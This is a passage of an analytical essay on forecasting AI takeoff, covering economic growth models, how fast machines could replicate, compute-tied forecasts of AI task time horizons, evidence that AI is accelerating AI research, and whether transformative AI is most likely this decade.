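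The model's growth forecasts have the same weakness. With its default settings, it predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They put more weight on the broader finding that growth can accelerate long before AI can do every task. In the model, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, although growth above 30 percent a year requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

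The higher elasticity explains part of the contrast with Jones and Tonetti. Unlimited AI labor in 30 percent of tasks can multiply the economy's total effective labor by at most 2.5 if σ is 0.61, but by at most 1.7 if σ is 0.3. In both cases the gain happens only once, and it produces rapid growth only if it arrives within a few years. In *GATE*, it arrives that quickly because the planner invests so much.

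Potlogea and Ho tested a slower version in which companies undervalue research, investors are uncertain, and workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks. When AI could do 40 percent of tasks, growth still reached 12 percent, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. But *GATE* does not model robots separately or allow for the time businesses take to adopt new technology. It also leaves out progress in technologies unrelated to AI, which would make growth faster. Its results are therefore useful for showing the direction of the loops' effect on growth, but much less useful for predicting dates.

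### Whether automated research or ordinary work matters more

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that automating ordinary work will bring greater benefits than automating science, though AI companies often expect the reverse. American labor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of this, and public research for perhaps another 0.2. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest came from better management, experience and the spread of existing ideas.

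The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 percent increase in all labor raises output by about 0.6 percent, roughly five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in research. Even if research caused all technological progress, as Bloom and colleagues assume, the effect of labor would still be twice that of research. Companies therefore have good reason to sell AI for office work before selling it for science.

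If research explains only half of general technological progress, the term for other technology is halved, but the threshold for explosive growth rises only from 13 percent to about 14 percent because chips contribute much more to the sum. Epoch AI's figures are stronger evidence against the idea that automated science would quickly enrich the whole economy than against the idea that AI could speed up its own development.

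Epoch AI also expects AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. It examined 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that 6 require only abstract reasoning, including just 1 of the 5 most important. The others involve handling samples, using laboratory equipment or managing long projects. AI that could do all this could also do much other work.

This argument is weaker for research on AI software, which people do almost entirely on computers. Coding agents already do a large part of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic, while most laboratory jobs have changed much less. Chip research falls in between, because engineers design circuits on computers but must test new manufacturing processes in factories.

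Research and ordinary work also support each other. Epoch AI expects automated software research to run short of compute for experiments unless companies get more chips. AI can help supply those chips only if it spreads through the chip industry and the businesses that serve it. Revenue from ordinary work also pays for the chips. Software progress can therefore get ahead of the rest of the economy for a while, but a lasting acceleration probably needs broad automation.

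### How fast machines could make more machines

If AI and robots could do every task in production, the first term of the condition, fY, would be 1 even if technology did not improve. Output would grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on how quickly the machines could build copies of themselves. Any technological progress would make that growth accelerate.

Today, a new factory is worth less without workers to run it, so industry cannot grow much faster than the workforce unless technology improves. Shulman argues that robots would remove this limit. An economy could then double its output by doubling its factories, power plants, robots and chips, much as a country with twice the population can produce about twice as much.

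Shulman gauges how fast this could go by comparing what machines cost with what they could earn. Shulman estimates that an H100 chip performs about as many calculations as a human brain. The chip costs $30,000, which a skilled worker paid $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. If better software made the chip as productive as that worker, it would earn back its price in under two weeks of continuous work.

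Buying chips much faster would make them more expensive, because chipmakers normally spread the cost of their factories over many years. In 2022, TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion and factories and equipment worth about $100 billion. TSMC would have had to charge about 2.4 times as much to pay for those factories and equipment out of a single year's sales. Chips that did work worth $100 an hour would still be well worth buying at that higher price.

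Robots and solar panels take longer to recover the money or energy spent making them. With good enough software, an industrial robot costing $50,000 to $100,000 could replace several factory workers, so Shulman expects it would pay for itself in well under a year. The best solar panels in sunny deserts produce the energy used to make them in about two-thirds of a year. Shulman thinks another tenfold improvement could cut the doubling time for energy to about a month, even counting the new panel factories.

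Biology shows that physics allows even faster copying. Duckweed, a small water plant, can double in a couple of days, and some bacteria that live on sunlight can do so in 12 hours. Shulman concludes from such comparisons that an economy run by machines might double every few months. But duckweed grows in water that already contains everything it needs, and its cells are far easier to copy than the thousands of suppliers behind one EUV machine.

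The wage comparison also becomes less favorable as AI spreads. A chip that earns $100 an hour while skilled labor is scarce will earn much less once there are billions like it. At $1 an hour, it would take 3.4 years to earn back its price, before electricity costs. Construction sets another limit, since an economy cannot double every few months while its chip factories take years to build. AI could shorten construction times by designing factories, directing robots and preparing permit applications, but nobody has shown that it can shorten them to weeks.

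Natural resources would eventually stop the doubling. Humanity uses about 10^13 watts of power, while sunlight delivers about 2 × 10^17 watts to the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5 percent of that would allow energy use to grow 1,000-fold, or ten doublings. Waste heat would become a serious problem at around that level, so Shulman expects further growth to move into space. The economy would reach this limit in two and a half years if each doubling took three months, but in more than two centuries at the present pace of about 24 years per doubling.

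Faster doubling would also make the initial size of an economy matter less. A world with a tenth of our output would have to double it about 3.3 times to reach our present level. That would take 79 years at today's pace, but a little over three years if output doubled every year, and ten months if it doubled every three months. These figures hold only if machines in the smaller world could copy themselves as quickly as they would in ours. That assumption is reasonable for solar panels and robots, which small factories can make, but less so for advanced chips, because even one chip factory needs a very large market.

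## What this means for forecasting takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If AI progress follows spending on compute, it should slow once that spending can no longer outgrow the economy. But if AI can speed up its own research on existing chips, takeoff could be over before spending reaches that limit.

### A forecast that ties progress to compute

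Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how a slowdown in compute would affect the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on effective training compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A·C)

Algorithmic efficiency follows Jones's equation for ideas, with experiment compute as the only research effort. When experiment compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency therefore soon grows at λ/β times the same rate. If training compute and experiment compute grow equally fast, then

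growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months while training compute also doubled at a steady rate. In this model, both can happen only if γ (gamma) is constant, where γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute when the algorithms stay the same. If compute doubled half as often, the time horizon would therefore also double half as often.

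Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. If experiment compute also rises tenfold and the algorithms improve accordingly, the time horizon becomes 7.7 times as long.

The test of whether γ is constant used two families of freely available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms but differ in size, so if γ is constant, plotting their time horizons against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95 percent after a correction for models whose training data had not grown with their size. The line held over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, but it flattened slightly at the top.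 Two families are also a small sample, and most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On these projections, AI reaches a time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The delay grows to seven years for AI that completes one-month tasks 80 percent of the time, because more of the progress needed to reach that reliability happens after the slowdown starts.

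Adding human researchers to the model changes little. With them included, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The forecast changes more if γ falls as compute grows, which raises the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

The model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assuming that only experiment compute improves the algorithms. Under this assumption, a million automated researchers would add nothing. Whitfill and colleagues say that the assumption is contestable and that their forecast would stop applying if such an explosion began.

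The link to the economy is clearest when spending on compute can grow only as fast as output. Compute would then grow by only about 53 percent a year. The time horizon of OpenAI's models grew at almost the same rate as compute, so the horizon would double every 20 months instead of every seven.

### Why the time horizon is growing faster

Progress has sped up since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold on the old trend. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, while the best model in March 2025 reached about one hour.

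These results do not contradict the predicted slowdown, which was not due until 2028. But in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon can grow tenfold a year only if compute also grows about tenfold a year. If compute has grown more slowly, either better software has made up the difference or the measurements have changed.

Faster growth in compute could explain part of the increase. Anthropic's spending on compute has risen about fourfold a year since 2023. If each dollar also bought 49 percent more compute every year, Anthropic's compute grew about sixfold a year, enough to explain roughly half of the speed-up. This estimate is probably too high, since chip rental prices rose in early 2026 and some of the compute serves customers.

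Developers have also moved compute into reinforcement learning. As long as it used only a small share of their compute, they could expand it much faster than their total supply grew. Some forecasters therefore expected the time horizon to return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

The best evidence that AI itself has accelerated software progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's performance data, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and the team was confident that faster growth in training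 compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check the explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

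If the pace of AI progress has doubled, AI must have far more than doubled effective research labor, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose software and training compute used to contribute equally to progress. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiment compute are equally important, tripling the pace of software progress without more experiment compute takes nine times as much labor.

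Cotra gets a range of four to nine after allowing for uncertainty in the first step. Cotra's guess for today is about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The number of staff that OpenAI's researchers would trade for their agents implies a much lower figure, about 1.7. These estimates are too far apart to settle how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

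Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR overstates AI's contribution to the acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45, and attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI after accounting for the growth in R&D compute.

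In this model, tripling software progress takes 7.4 times as much labor if compute stays on its old trend, but only 4.2 times as much if the company has twice the R&D compute that trend implies. The part of the acceleration that comes from extra compute will last only as long as companies can keep buying more, while the part from AI labor could continue on existing chips.

### Whether the measurements have changed

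METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, records how long they take, and fits a curve that predicts an AI system's chance of success from that time. By May 2026, the best models had become too capable for the existing tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, so the November update needed longer tasks.

The evidence suggests that growth rates are fairly stable, although a change of tasks could create a false trend. METR (2026) had already changed its tasks in January, and the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 stayed at 196 days, though METR did not retest the oldest models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. METR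 may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

The time horizons themselves are less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Comparisons between different sets of tasks also give different growth rates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay from earlier in 2026, gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, then the best model METR had measured. An increase from five hours in late 2025 to 27 a year later is a doubling about every five months, slower than METR's fitted trend.

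The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examines results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with task length. Extending time horizons from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending them from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks cannot explain the rapid growth since then.

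It is less clear how well these tasks represent AI research. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If takeoff requires this kind of judgment, the 27-hour figure makes it look closer than it is.

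Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with data from inside AI companies. Naam estimates that time horizons at an 80 percent success rate are 33 times as long on benchmarks as for real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as for real work at Google. OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, so even an excellent system might not succeed 80 percent of the time.

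The gap is smaller at a success rate of 50 percent. OpenAI's success rates for October suggest that its agents' time horizon on real work was around two hours or slightly more. The trend is also more encouraging than Naam's comparison implies. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. So unless the mix of tasks had changed, the length of the tasks they could handle at the March level of reliability more than doubled in seven months.

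Changes in measurement therefore probably explain little of the faster growth, but the benchmarks overstate how much real research AI can do. More R&D compute and better software, partly produced by AI, are more likely causes. The table shows why it matters whether the faster growth lasts. It starts from 27 hours in November 2026, with 167 working hours to a month and 2,000 to a year.

| Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
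|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's latest trend) | September 2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 7 months (2019 to 2025 trend) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| 20 months (compute spending grows only with GDP) | spring 2031 | early 2037 |

At the fastest pace, AI would reach both milestones before spending had to slow. Errors in the starting point also matter less when growth is fast. If the true time horizon were lower by a factor of 2.3, the dates in the first row would be about four months later and those in the last row two years later.

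### What a sudden loss of compute would do

A war or an international agreement might suddenly take away most of a company's chips during takeoff. A calculation based on the AI Futures Model, a simulation from the forecasters who wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make takeoff about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. The calculation compares a company whose compute stays constant with one whose compute falls to a tenth and stays there.

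The cut applies equally to experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. The company keeps its best model, so capability does not fall. But the company can add training compute to that model only a tenth as fast as before, so progress immediately becomes ten times slower. Progress then partly recovers because software keeps improving, which makes each new unit of compute achieve more. Eventually capability grows at the same rate as software efficiency.

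Software also improves more slowly, because researchers can run fewer experiments. Suppose that a tenfold cut in compute divides research output by 10^λ. The lasting slowdown is then

slowdown = 10^((λ+β)/(1+β))

With illustrative values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, progress is six times slower. If ideas do not get harder to find, β is zero and the slowdown is 10^λ, as in the earlier calculation for automated research. If they get harder to find very quickly, the slowdown approaches a factor of ten.

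The difficulty of finding ideas matters because the company with fewer chips needs more efficient software to reach the same capability, so it has to find more of the difficult improvements. When progress is six times slower, its software has to be about 1.7 times as efficient as the other company's at that capability.

The estimate depends most on how fast software is improving now, which is very uncertain. How much research output changes with experiment compute is also uncertain, and the modelers estimated it by polling AI researchers. They treat training as one continuous run. The cut would slow a company down more if it had to train a new model from scratch.

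The sixfold slowdown is consistent with the earlier result that a world with a tenth of the compute would be only about 17 months behind, because the two calculations make different assumptions about compute growth. The 17-month figure assumes that the smaller world's compute keeps growing as fast as the larger world's, so it reaches each level a fixed time later. In the AI Futures calculation, compute stops growing, so the company with fewer chips never reaches the amount of compute the other already has.

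A fixed delay adds the same number of months to any forecast, while a slowdown multiplies the time that remains. A sixfold slowdown would add five years to a takeoff that would have taken one year with constant compute, and 15 months to one that would have taken three months. The delay formula is a better guide to a world whose economy has always been smaller but keeps growing, while the AI Futures estimate is more relevant to a sudden and lasting cut in compute. If compute started growing again after the cut, the slowdown would add less time.

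### Why transformative AI may be most likely this decade

Several forecasters have argued that AI is more likely to transform the economy in the next few years than in any later period of similar length, because compute cannot keep growing this fast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected spending on the largest computer clusters to reach hundreds of billions or perhaps a trillion dollars by 2030, with little room to rise further. Chip designers were also making large, one-time gains by specializing chips for AI, and growing research teams were using up the easiest software improvements.

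Aschenbrenner thought that AI might be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027. If one-time gains did not produce such AI by about the early 2030s, he expected much slower progress.

The cost of recent training systems suggests how large the slowdown could be. In 2024, the largest systems had about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $4 to $5 billion. The data center being built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, was expected to have 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips in 2026, at a cost of $22 to $28 billion. On this trend, a training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is slightly more than the five largest American spenders combined were expected to spend on all their capital projects in 2026.

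Compute per training system has grown about 3.55-fold a year since 2022. If spending per system stopped rising after 2028, compute would grow only as chips became cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. The roughly 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years to repeat.

Suppose nobody knows how much compute transformative AI requires, and every further tenfold increase is equally likely to be enough. If compute growth slows from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, the chance of reaching the required amount in any given year falls to about a quarter of what it was. Slower growth in experiment compute would also slow software progress, so the chance might fall by a similar factor even if better algorithms could replace some of the compute.

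Training data may also become scarce. By one estimate, an efficient training run on the 2028 system would need about 1,400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, contained about 240 trillion before 2023. Developers can repeat the data, generate more with AI, or train on video, but data becomes less useful each time it is repeated.

Ege Erdil, who also expects compute growth to slow, argued for longer timelines in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He thought AI still lacked important abilities, such as carrying out long projects reliably, and would need far more compute to acquire them. He also doubted that software research could accelerate for long without more chips for experiments. On this view, the slowdown would probably come before AI could do most remote jobs, and full automation would take decades.

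Progress since then has been faster than this view suggests, at least in software. But the weak results on METR's judgment tasks support Erdil's concern about missing abilities. Erdil's doubts about software research remain hard to test, because compute for experiments has kept growing while AI has taken over more of the work.

One of the three main replies to the forecast of a sharp slowdown is that investors may keep increasing their spending if AI earns enough. A product that is mildly useful to everyone might bring a company around $100 billion a year, while AI that could do people's jobs would compete for tens of trillions of dollars in wages. With outside funding, OpenAI and Anthropic's current combined revenue could support a $140 billion training system, but a $770 billion system would require much higher sales.

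Compute might also grow faster than 1.4-fold a year after spending slows. If chip companies accepted lower profit margins, the same money would buy more chips. Competition over margins could plausibly cut a system's cost by at most about 60 percent, which is equivalent to less than three years of compute growth at 1.4-fold a year. If spending per system kept rising by 10 percent a year, compute would grow about 1.55-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045 instead of 2050.

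But the slowdown could be worse than the calculation implies. Chips have become cheaper partly because chipmakers have kept spending more on research, and they may stop increasing that spending if sales level off. The effect would be delayed, since research paid for during the present boom may take years to produce better chips.

The strongest reply is that software progress might accelerate without more spending. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. According to the subtitle of Cotra's essay, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That extrapolation assumes that harder ideas, weak judgment and limited compute for experiments will not soon slow progress. It is a poor basis for a forecast if Tadepalli is right that more than half of the acceleration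 came from other causes.

Rapid growth in compute makes a breakthrough more likely even if AI never does its own research, so the case for transformative AI this decade does not depend on a software explosion. A slowdown in spending would lower the chance afterwards, but it would not rule out transformative AI in the 2030s, because AI companies would by then have far more chips than they do now.

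### How to tell which forecast is right

Better data from AI companies would make it easier to tell these explanations apart. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute. The most useful test would be a period when a company's R&D compute grew more slowly. If progress slowed in proportion, that would support Whitfill and colleagues' model, but if it kept accelerating, AI labor would be the better explanation.

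Neither measure would show whether AI was enlarging the economy that pays for it. To show that, economists would need to find faster growth in businesses that use AI, excluding spending on data center construction. The table compares three cases, using estimates from this and earlier sections. Progress could move from one case to another, for example if software accelerated first and the rest of the economy followed several years later.

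| Case | Pace | Role of economic size | Observations that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tied to GDP | Compute grows about 53 percent a year, and the time horizon doubles about every 20 months. | A world with a tenth of the output is about five years behind if its chips and software are equally good, and further behind if they are not. | AI capital spending levels off as a share of GDP, and the time horizon grows more slowly as compute growth falls. |
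| Software-only acceleration | Doubling times keep getting shorter until experiments, training time or new ideas become the limit. | The economy determines how many chips are available at the start. A tenfold cut makes takeoff about six times slower. | Progress speeds up while a company's R&D compute stays constant, and AI becomes good at choosing research questions as well as answering them. |
| Full economic feedback | Growth is limited at first by the time needed to build factories and power plants, then accelerates as AI and robots do more of that work. | A world with a tenth of the output has to double it about 3.3 times to catch up, and may be too small to support advanced chip factories. | Productivity rises quickly outside the AI industry, AI revenue keeps pace with spending on compute, and companies build chip factories much faster. |
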